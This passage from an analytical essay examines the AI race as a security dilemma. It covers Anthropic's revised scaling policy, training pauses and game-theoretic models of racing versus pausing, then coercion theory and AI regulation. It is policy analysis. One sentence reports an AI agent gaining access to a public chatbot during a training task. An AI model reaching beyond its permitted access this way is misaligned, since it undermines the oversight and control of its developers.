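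It is hardest to show that companies speed up because of one another's protective steps, since profit would explain much of what they do. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has raised $20 billion in a single funding round. Companies with that much invested in them would launch products, court business customers and train larger models even if they thought every rival perfectly safe. Fear explains more when a company gives up a precaution that it says it would keep if others did too, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

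### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment, regardless of what competitors did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

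Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since 24 February 2026, no longer contains the unconditional pledge. In it, Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

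Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition in its announcement. It wrote that the thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not establish that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. An authority that wanted to order a halt at a set level of danger would face the same difficulty. Anthropic also doubted that one company could meet the highest security requirements alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which judges that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

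The remaining promises are conditional, and most concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
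| It has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table leaves out the most likely situation, in which a few companies are close together and at least one of them is careless or hard to judge. Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has therefore promised to wait when it would lose little by waiting, or when its competitors are already safe, but not in the situation that a security dilemma makes most dangerous.

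The new version also lets Anthropic justify going ahead partly by its marginal risk, the danger its models add to what other developers' models already pose. Each company can truthfully make that argument while all of them together create a risk that none would have accepted alone. To check its use of the argument, Anthropic requires itself to publish its analysis of the competition and the steps it took to encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role in a decision, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must all approve.

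Opinions differ on whether Anthropic broke its word. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity points out that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but concedes that it was easy to read the policy as a binding promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now trust no laboratory's safety promises. This loss of trust matters for a race whoever is right. Anthropic had been among the easiest companies to believe, and a company that might hold back if its rivals did needs some reason to believe what they say.

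### Pledges and pauses after the summer

In July 2026, AI company employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Amodei used the same phrase for his own proposal to slow down. He committed Anthropic to the proposal's first step, embedded evaluators, without waiting for other companies. These evaluators are outsiders with ongoing access much like an employee's. They check whether a company follows its stated safety practices, examine how it trains its models, and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

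Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, promised to do the same. Musk also backed Amodei, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release what they developed.

Evaluators can tell competitors and the public whether a company is as careful as it claims. Mutual restraint is hard to arrange without that knowledge, although evaluators do not slow anyone down themselves. thezvi writes that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Evaluation has still produced uncomfortable findings. Anthropic invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to review its internal data and interview its staff. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified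 tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, links the pause to several security incidents, including one in which an AI agent gained access to a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI said the pause hurt it competitively, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories kept to comparable standards.

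Anthropic took its largest step on 30 November. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that the company also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of one, but continued smaller research projects.

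### How far the companies held back

Two competitors gave up training time though no authority forced them to, which is some reason for optimism. OpenAI did so without any assurance that others would follow. Six weeks is a substantial part of a lead that rarely exceeds a few months, yet investors did not obviously punish Anthropic for it. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, and Amodei's essay contained other commercial news. The pledges on evaluators are a better sign, because OpenAI matched Anthropic's within days, so one company's restraint drew similar restraint from its main rival instead of escalation.

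The companies stopped little of their work. *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that both kept releasing frontier models through the autumn and said they meant to slow the work, not end it. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, three weeks before it announced the delay. OpenAI paused after failures in its own systems, which gave it reasons to stop that had nothing to do with its competitors, so its pause is poor evidence that a company would stop before anything went wrong. Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence of that, but six weeks may be short enough for it to keep its position against competitors.

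The sceptic's reading seems closer to the truth about a halt, and the optimist's about smaller steps. Despite competition, the companies could give up weeks, and perhaps some sales, but neither gave up its position at the frontier. Amodei has indirectly indicated how much further Anthropic might go if its rivals had to follow. He wants the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one, while Anthropic is voluntarily trying out a 14-day wait.

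## Prisoner's dilemma or problem of trust: models of the race

One test for a security dilemma is whether a competitor would hold back if its rivals did, and game theorists build their models of the race around the same question. If each side does better by racing no matter what its rival does, they call the situation a prisoner's dilemma. If each side would rather pause as long as the other does too, they call it a trust game, or stag hunt. An observer sees both sides racing in either case, but the remedies differ.

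Company leaders tend to describe the race as a problem of trust. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor did too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so". Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. These answers are weak evidence of motives, so it helps to look at what each side stands to gain or lose.

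### Two games with numbers

Suppose two equal sides each decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause or race. The numbers below are invented for illustration. They show what a side gets from its own choice, given what its rival does. In the prisoner's dilemma they are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 5 | 1 |

A side that races instead of pausing gets 5 rather than 3 if its rival pauses, and 1 rather than 0 if its rival races. Both sides therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. Better information would not help them, since each side would race even if it knew the other would pause.

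In the trust game, racing against a rival that pauses is worth less than a joint pause, perhaps because a side that builds superintelligence alone may still lose control of it:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

This game has two stable outcomes, both sides pausing and both sides racing. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. A side's best choice depends on the probability p that it thinks the other will pause. Pausing yields 4 if the other side pauses and 0 if it races, for an average of 4p. Racing yields 3 if the other side pauses and 2 if it races, for an average of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pausing is therefore at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3. A side that puts the chance at 60% will race, even though it would much rather that both paused.

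The threshold depends on the payoffs. If a joint pause were worth 10 instead of 4, a side would need to be only 2/9, or about 22%, confident that its rival would pause. If a joint pause were still worth 4 but pausing while the rival raced were worth −10 instead of 0, it would need to be 12/13, or about 92%, confident. Sides that are terrified of being left behind can therefore find it almost impossible to stop, even in a trust game.

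### How competition erodes precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) introduced the model from which most later ones start. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise, there is a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if another team succeeds, so at full enmity a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

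More teams and more enmity usually increase the risk of disaster. If no team knows how capable any team is, itself included, and the maximum capability is 2, the paper's formulas imply that two fully hostile teams take every precaution and run no risk, but five run a 60% risk. Each of the five expects to win only one time in five, so it will seldom face the danger of its own shortcuts, but a shortcut improves its chance of winning as much as it would with two teams. Halving the enmity among the five lowers the risk to 20%.

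Surprisingly, teams can become more dangerous as they learn more. With two fully hostile teams and the same maximum capability, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, one-third if each knows only its own, and 5/12 (about 42%) if each knows both. When capabilities are public, the leader knows how easily the runner-up could overtake it by cutting corners, and keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. A team that doesn't know its lead can't adjust its safety this way. But if enmity and the importance of capability are both low, full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

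This does not mean that inspection is harmful, because the information in the model is about each team's capability, and no team can choose to stop. In a trust game, each side needs to know whether the other has paused. An inspector who could confirm a pause without revealing how close behind the rival is would avoid the danger that Armstrong and colleagues found.

### The case for a trust game

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions of people who want to race, but argue that superintelligence still creates a trust game. The assumptions are that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care about survival above all.

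Racing to build superintelligence risks war, because a nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent would have reason to attack its rival's data centres or chip factories before the project finished. It also risks loss of control, because a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could defeat those of its own government too. Katzke and Futerman add that a lead would be decisive only if capabilities grew extremely fast, which is also when control would be hardest. Even an obedient superintelligence would give the people who ran it so much power at home that democracy might not survive. A government that accepted all this would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would race only if it believed that others would.

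Their example gives each side 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one cooperates, the printed table gives that side 2 and the racer 0, which would make cooperation the better choice in every case and leave no problem of trust. The argument works only if those two payoffs are swapped. With that correction, the calculation above gives a threshold of 1/9, so each side would need only about 11% confidence that the other will cooperate. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be enough even if it is far from perfect.

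Another example in the paper requires much more confidence in the rival's restraint. An American government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not, which it considers just as bad. It therefore builds. It would hold back only if it thought the chance of China building was below 10%, meaning it was more than 90% confident in Chinese restraint. The example leaves out the risks of war and of tyranny at home, which would lower the confidence required, but people who favour racing are likely to think those risks small. Imperfect inspection could therefore be sufficient or useless in a trust game, depending on how dangerous governments believe racing to be.

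### A dividing line between the two games

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), derives the condition that determines whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI and receive A, while the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance is x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents catastrophic risks such as misuse, loss of control or war.

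| | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | ½A + ½B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Accelerate** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | ½A + ½B − c |

Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from ½ to 1 − x, and being first is worth A − B more than being second. The gain is therefore (½ − x)(A − B). If the gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, they are in what RAND calls a coordination game, which has the same structure as the trust game above.

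Suppose, with invented figures, that A is 10, B is 2 and x is ¼. The gain from accelerating alone is then 2. If c is 1, a country facing a baseline rival gets 7 by accelerating and 6 by holding back, so it accelerates. If c is 3, it gets 5 by accelerating and still gets 6 by holding back. The minimum confidence it needs that its rival will hold back is the gain divided by the cost, which is 2/3 when c is 3 and 1/5 when c is 10.

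Two of the model's assumptions limit what it can show about a halt. First, AGI always arrives, so the baseline is building it more slowly and carefully, and stopping is not an option. Second, the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A country therefore adds no danger by accelerating after its rival has, and it can never gain by holding back alone. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second accelerating country might add to the risk, which would change the game.

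In the repeated version, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, and earn interim returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Let q be the chance that a round passes without AGI, C a country's return per round when both stay at baseline, and F its return when it accelerates alone. If each country has to keep to one pace throughout, joint restraint is stable when

((1 − q)/q) × [(½ − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

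In the example with c = 1, the bracket equals 1. C has to exceed F by about 0.11 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and by 1 if the chance is 50%. A long wait can make cooperation stable in what would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma, but only if careful development earns more in the meantime than accelerating alone. That seems doubtful for companies that win customers by releasing models sooner.

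The condition for cooperation is easier to meet when countries can react to each other. Under a "grim trigger", both stay at baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. A country that breaks the deal gets F once and then only D, the return when both accelerate. Cooperation can last if AGI is distant enough and C is greater than D. This threat works only if each country can detect the other's acceleration. It also weakens if AGI becomes more likely with each round, because less time remains to punish a defector. An agreement might then be hardest to keep shortly before AGI arrives.

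### Four worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint without peer review, ask when self-interest alone would lead two states to pause work on superintelligence. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Their model has four variables:

- The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard.
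- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states. A catastrophe is worth −C to each.
- Uncertainty, σ, determines how much luck matters. The paper presents it as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in the formulas one of the states always succeeds, and a higher σ just makes the lead count for less.

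In this model, each of two states either races to build superintelligence or pauses to make it safe, and one of them eventually builds it. There is no risk of catastrophe if the winner paused, and a 15% risk if it raced. The 15% figure is based on expert surveys, including one in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction, but such estimates are very uncertain. Racing is faster, so with σ at 0.1, a state that races against an equal that pauses wins about 82% of the time.

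What a state should do then depends on how large C is. Above one threshold it pauses if its rival does, and above another it pauses even if its rival races. The two states' thresholds together produce four worlds:

| World | How the states behave | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Preemption** | Fear of the rival's victory outweighs fear of catastrophe | Both race |
| **Trust** | Each will pause if it expects the other to | Both pause, or both race |
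| **Subversion** | The frontrunner pauses anyway, and the laggard tries to overtake it | Only the laggard races |
| **Safe Harmony** | Racing offers too little to justify the risk | Both pause |

The formulas in the paper's appendix give the following values of C for two equally capable states:

| | Joint pause is stable from | Pausing pays even against a racer from |
|---|---|---|
| **W = 1, σ = 0.1** | 1.6 | 8.9 |
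| **W = 1, σ = 0.2** | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| **W = 0.7, σ = 0.1** | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, the states are in Preemption if C is below 1.6, in Trust between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony above that. With W at 1, a safe loss is worth 0, so a state that thinks catastrophe is no worse than defeat has a C of 0 and will race. It becomes willing to join a pause once it thinks catastrophe is worse than defeat by 1.6 times the difference between defeat and victory. More uncertainty lowers both thresholds because cutting corners then helps the racer less, and its chance of beating an equal that pauses falls from 82% to 68%. A smaller winner's advantage also lowers both thresholds because there is less to win.

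A lead makes the frontrunner more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. Suppose the frontrunner is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both states make the same choice, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. Once C passes about 1.4, the frontrunner will pause even if the laggard races, but the laggard will not join a pause until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values they are in Subversion, where the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the frontrunner pauses. Two equal states would both join a pause once C reached 1.6. In the model, Amodei's plan to widen the American lead before slowing down would make the United States more willing to pause, as he expects, but it would also make the other side harder to bring in.

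Roussel and colleagues think states are moving towards a stable pause because the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Park summit and the safety institutes that governments founded afterwards. In one poll, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But the model depends on what governments believe, and none of this evidence quantifies C.

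### What the models leave out

All of these results depend on who the players are, what they want and what they believe. RAND and Roussel and colleagues treat each country as one person with one set of aims, though Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president also has to win elections, which reward short-term decisions. There are also more than two competitors. Suppose one racer is enough to spoil a joint pause, and a state has four rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of pausing. The chance that all four pause is 66%, just short of the two-thirds that the small trust game requires.

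Developers also choose their speed more than once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate and disaster becomes possible once capabilities get ahead of it. The same pattern holds. When the risk is low, keeping pace with safety is not a stable outcome and firms race. At intermediate risk both racing and restraint are stable, and at high risk only restraint is. The model is about profit-seeking firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China.

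Fudenberg and Koh also show that if firms learn of each other's progress only when a model is released, one of them can speed up unseen and keep the lead it gains. With a six-month delay before rivals find out, and safety research advancing at half the firms' top speed, that lead equals three months of work at full speed. At intermediate risk, a long enough delay can make restraint fail. They suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay.

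The payoffs are also assumptions, and the 15% risk is open to challenge from both sides. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI poses several catastrophic risks that are largely independent, and that solving alignment would remove only one of them. As a hypothetical example, five independent risks of 3% each would combine to about 14%. On the other hand, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concedes that its model wrongly assumes conquest by a rival is as bad as destruction. States would probably prefer to be conquered. If the risk of catastrophe is low, a state may then be more tempted to break an agreement, because losing the race that follows would be bearable.

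There is a little evidence about how real people behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and they took more risks when they fell behind. That fits the laggard in Subversion. But the risk in the experiment fell only on the player who took it, so the result is weak evidence of how people treat a danger they share with their rivals.

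Differences in belief may matter most. The RAND model and that of Roussel and colleagues both assume that the two sides agree about the danger. Rendall and colleagues expect even responsible actors to disagree about what is safe, and think officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind. In the RAND example, one government that doubts the danger is enough to start the race. If one government believes the cost of accelerating is 3 and the other believes it is 1, the second will accelerate whatever the first does. If the first understands this, it will accelerate too, although it would have kept to a joint baseline with a partner that shared its fears.

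Doubt about the other side can alone have the same effect. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm would stop if its rival did, but suspects the rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. If trust is intermediate, they may stop at once or race to the end. If it is high, two rational firms will very probably stop. Katzke and Futerman hope that states could establish trust largely by showing each other that they are rational. The model supports this hope only where trust is already fairly high.

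### Penalties or information

In a prisoner's dilemma, an authority can halt a race only by changing the payoffs from racing. Even if inspectors assured each side that the other had paused, both would still race. A penalty can prevent this if it is large enough and the racer expects to incur it. But Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh the stakes when a state believes that its survival depends on the outcome.

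If the race is a trust game, stopping it may not require penalties. In such a game, neither side has a reason to race if it can see that the other has paused and can respond in time if the other resumes. The information must be reliable and arrive quickly, and states must be willing to provide it even though inspection may expose their secrets. However, *Racing to Ruin* finds that faster detection sometimes tempts each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop. An agreement to stop on the same date would reduce that temptation.

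In Subversion, the laggard races because it already knows the frontrunner has paused, so only the laggard needs a penalty or an inducement. A share in the benefits of the winner's AI would be one inducement, since it would reduce the winner's advantage.

The statements of the people involved fit different games. Amodei is willing to wait longer if his rivals have to wait too, as one would expect in a trust game. President Trump objects that America is ahead and must not lose its position, which sounds more like a player who would race even if a rival had paused. If both mean what they say, reliable information might be enough to slow the American companies, but the American government would also need to see a larger danger in racing or a smaller prize for winning.

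## What coercion must achieve to stop a race

The classic proposal for changing the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma is to place a power above both sides that can punish either for racing. Its best-known advocate is the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who wrote just after the English Civil War.

### Hobbes and the common power

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argues that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or with help from others. Nobody is therefore strong enough to feel safe, and the sensible precaution is to overpower others before they become a threat. Even people content with what they have must do this, because some of their neighbours enjoy conquest and will eventually defeat anyone who only defends. Hobbes called this distrust "diffidence", and it is close to the security dilemma that Herz described three centuries later.

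Hobbes thought people should be willing to give up their freedom to do as they like if others do the same, but he didn't think a promise was enough. In the chapter of *Leviathan* on contracts, he explains that whoever keeps such a promise first has no assurance that the other will follow, and "does but betray himself to his enemy". A common power solves this problem if it has the right and the strength to make both keep their word. Because everyone knows it will punish whoever breaks the promise, the person who has to go first no longer has a good reason to be afraid.

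A common power can therefore help in a trust game too. In the earlier numerical example, a side needed to be two-thirds confident that its rival would pause. If racing carried an average penalty of 1, one-third confidence would be enough. The rival would also be easier to trust, because it would face the same penalty.

Hobbes also saw that a sovereign can keep peace only within its own borders. Kings have no power above them, so they remain in the "posture of gladiators", with guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. He found this more bearable than a war among individuals, because rulers who guard against one another also protect their subjects' work. His reasoning is less reassuring if the rivalry could produce an AI that no ruler can control.

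### Taking by force, deterring and compelling

A power above the competitors can use brute force or coercion, a distinction Schelling draws in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of a 1966 book on military threats. Force takes or blocks something directly, and it works if the user is strong enough, whatever the other side wants. Coercion threatens harm that the other side can avoid by complying. Prison can do either. It keeps criminals off the streets by holding many of them, but if it is meant to deter crime, it has succeeded when few people need to be locked up.

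A government uses force when it cuts the electricity to a data centre, and coercion when it threatens the owner with a fine. Force can only accomplish what needs no cooperation, so it can shut down a known data centre but cannot make engineers reveal a hidden one.

In the chapter *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling divides coercion into deterring, which keeps someone from starting an action, and compelling, which makes someone act. To deter, a state can set up its threat and wait, since the other side has to make the first move. To compel, it usually has to act first and set a deadline that gives the other side enough time to comply, but not so much that it can ignore the demand. The state must also make clear how much compliance is enough.

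Schelling notes that making someone stop what they are already doing is in some ways like compelling. Halting the AI race would require this, because companies are already training frontier models. A ban on models much larger than any yet built would be closer to deterrence and probably easier to enforce, since nobody would have to give up work in progress.

Either kind of order needs a clear boundary. It is easy to tell a government to stop flying spy planes over a country, but harder to tell it to stop subversion, which is complex and hard to observe. Frontier training falls in between. A limit on training compute would be fairly clear, but developers might respond with what Schelling calls salami tactics. A child told not to go in the water first dips his feet from the bank, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and the parent never sees an obvious violation. A developer could similarly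 keep each training run just below the limit while making its models more capable by other means.

A halt also has to last. Schelling points out that when compliance means sustained good behaviour, the coercer needs a guarantee or must be able to repeat the threat. In June 1945, French troops occupied a valley in northern Italy against Allied policy. President Truman stopped issuing supplies to the French army until the troops left. This worked because the army depended completely on those supplies. An authority that controlled the supply of advanced chips would have similar leverage over AI developers, who need new chips to stay at the frontier.

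### Four conditions for an enforcer

These arguments suggest four conditions for an authority or state that wants to halt a race by coercion:

1. It can detect a violation early enough to act.
2. It can reach the violator, through its people, money or machines.
3. It can threaten a penalty that outweighs the gain from racing and that the violator believes it will impose.
4. It can assure those who comply that it will not harm them anyway.

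The fourth condition, assurance, is easy to overlook. In Schelling's example, "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will prevent the shot. An enemy who expects an attack even if it complies has more reason to strike first, so a threat without assurance can hasten the act it was meant to prevent. Assurance is harder to give when compelling an action than when deterring one. A state that demands a one-mile retreat must show that it won't then demand a second mile.

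In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), the political scientist Reid Pauly uses the bargaining over Iran's nuclear programme to argue that even severe and believable threats can fail when the assurance that comes with them is not credible. He describes an "assurance dilemma", in which making a threat more severe or more believable also makes it harder for the target to believe that compliance will bring safety. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of his later book, sets out the dilemma in more detail. *The Art of Coercion*, Brown University's page about that book, says that strong states succeed only a third of the time. That figure is for coercion between states, so a government dealing with its own companies may do better.

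### How large the penalty must be

The prisoner's dilemma given earlier shows how the conditions depend on one another. In it, racing gained a side 2 if its rival paused and 1 if its rival raced. Now suppose that an enforcer detects and punishes a racer with probability d, and that the penalty is F. On average, racing costs d × F. Pausing is at least as good as racing, whatever the rival does, once

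d × F ≥ 2.

If the enforcer catches 40% of violations, the penalty must be at least 5. A smaller penalty may stop only one competitor and give the other an easier win. For example, if the penalty averages 1.5 over all violations, caught or not, racing brings a net gain of 0.5 against a rival that pauses but a net loss of 0.5 against a rival that races. The stable outcome is then for one side to race while the other pauses.

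The required penalty rises with the prize and falls as detection becomes more likely. The table compares the original prize of 5 for racing alone with a prize of 13, which raises the gain from 2 to 10.

| | 80% detection | 40% detection | 10% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prize of 5** | 2.5 | 5 | 20 |
| **Prize of 13** | 12.5 | 25 | 100 |

Both changes are plausible for AI. The prize would grow if developers came to believe that superintelligence was near, and detection would become harder if they learned to train powerful models with less compute. Together, the changes in the table raise the required penalty from 5 to 100.

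No enforcer can raise its penalties indefinitely. A company cannot pay more than it owns, and a winner with superintelligence might be too powerful for anyone to punish. Detecting a violation after the race is over is also of little use. When the prize is large enough, an enforcer has to prevent violations directly, for example by withholding chips, because no later punishment would deter them.

The same calculation shows why assurance matters as much as the penalty. Let w be the chance that the enforcer punishes a side that did pause, by mistake or in bad faith. Pausing now costs w × F on average, so the condition becomes

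(d − w) × F ≥ 2.

With detection at 40%, a 10% chance of wrongful punishment raises the required penalty from 5 to about 6.7, and a 30% chance raises it to 20. If the chance of wrongful punishment is also 40%, no penalty is large enough, because a side is as likely to be punished for pausing as for racing. The formula also shows how Pauly's dilemma can undermine enforcement. Suppose an enforcer doubles the penalty from 5 to 10, but this convinces the sides that they face a 25% chance of punishment even if they pause. The left-hand side falls from 2 to 1.5, so the larger penalty deters less.

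### A government over its own companies

Coercion is easiest when a national government is dealing with companies on its own territory. It can demand documents, send inspectors and protect employees who report violations. The companies' offices, bank accounts and many of their data centres are within its reach. Its penalties can go well beyond fines. Courts and published rules also give companies some assurance that they will not be punished if they obey the law.

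It has several instruments to choose from:

- Licensing requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model. The government can refuse before any harm occurs, and it is easier to prove that a company had no licence than that its model was dangerous.
- Audits improve detection, but they deter only if a bad result has consequences.
- Fines work by coercion, and have to be large compared with what the company gains by racing.
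- Control of compute can work by force. A company without enough chips or electricity cannot train a frontier model, whatever it hopes to gain.
- Nationalisation puts competing projects under one owner. It would end their race with one another, but the government might then race against other states itself. The prospect of it also weakens assurance, because a company that expects to lose its business anyway has less reason to comply.

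Governments were using only some of these instruments by late 2026. The European Union had the strongest of the powers described here. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate models and require a provider to restrict a model's availability in the European market, withdraw it or recall it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion. But the Act works mainly by controlling access to the European market, and the leading American companies do much of their training elsewhere.

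American states have mostly required transparency from AI developers. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has gone further by requiring safety audits, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), and California has added a process for validating AI auditors.

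These laws improve detection much more than they increase the penalty. California's maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million, while Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public. A company might still comply to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits, but the fine would not persuade it to give up a place at the frontier. The California and New York laws also do not set a level of capability at which training must stop.

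The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers:

- internal controls to monitor models during training and use
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the others

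Trump described the Accord as "morally binding". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

The signatories have since set some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic met with officials on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have their board committees complete a first review by then. The dates will make it easier to see who has kept the promise. The Accord provides no penalty for a company that hasn't, though its customers and investors may care.

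Existing law provides some enforcement. Baker Botts reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, which should force executives to testify and hand over documents. But existing law may also punish restraint. Crowell & Moring mentions antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Whatever the merits of those suits, a company that fears one has a reason not to coordinate a slowdown with its rivals. Unlike a voluntary agreement, a law requiring them all to slow down could remove that risk.

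Congress could still add stronger powers. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law as of early December. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and includes risk management and outside evaluation. The original version would have barred states from adding their own obligations in some areas. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors proposed in November to let stricter state laws stand. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, find it unclear what they will do about AI and think states may move faster.

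### Why governments hold back

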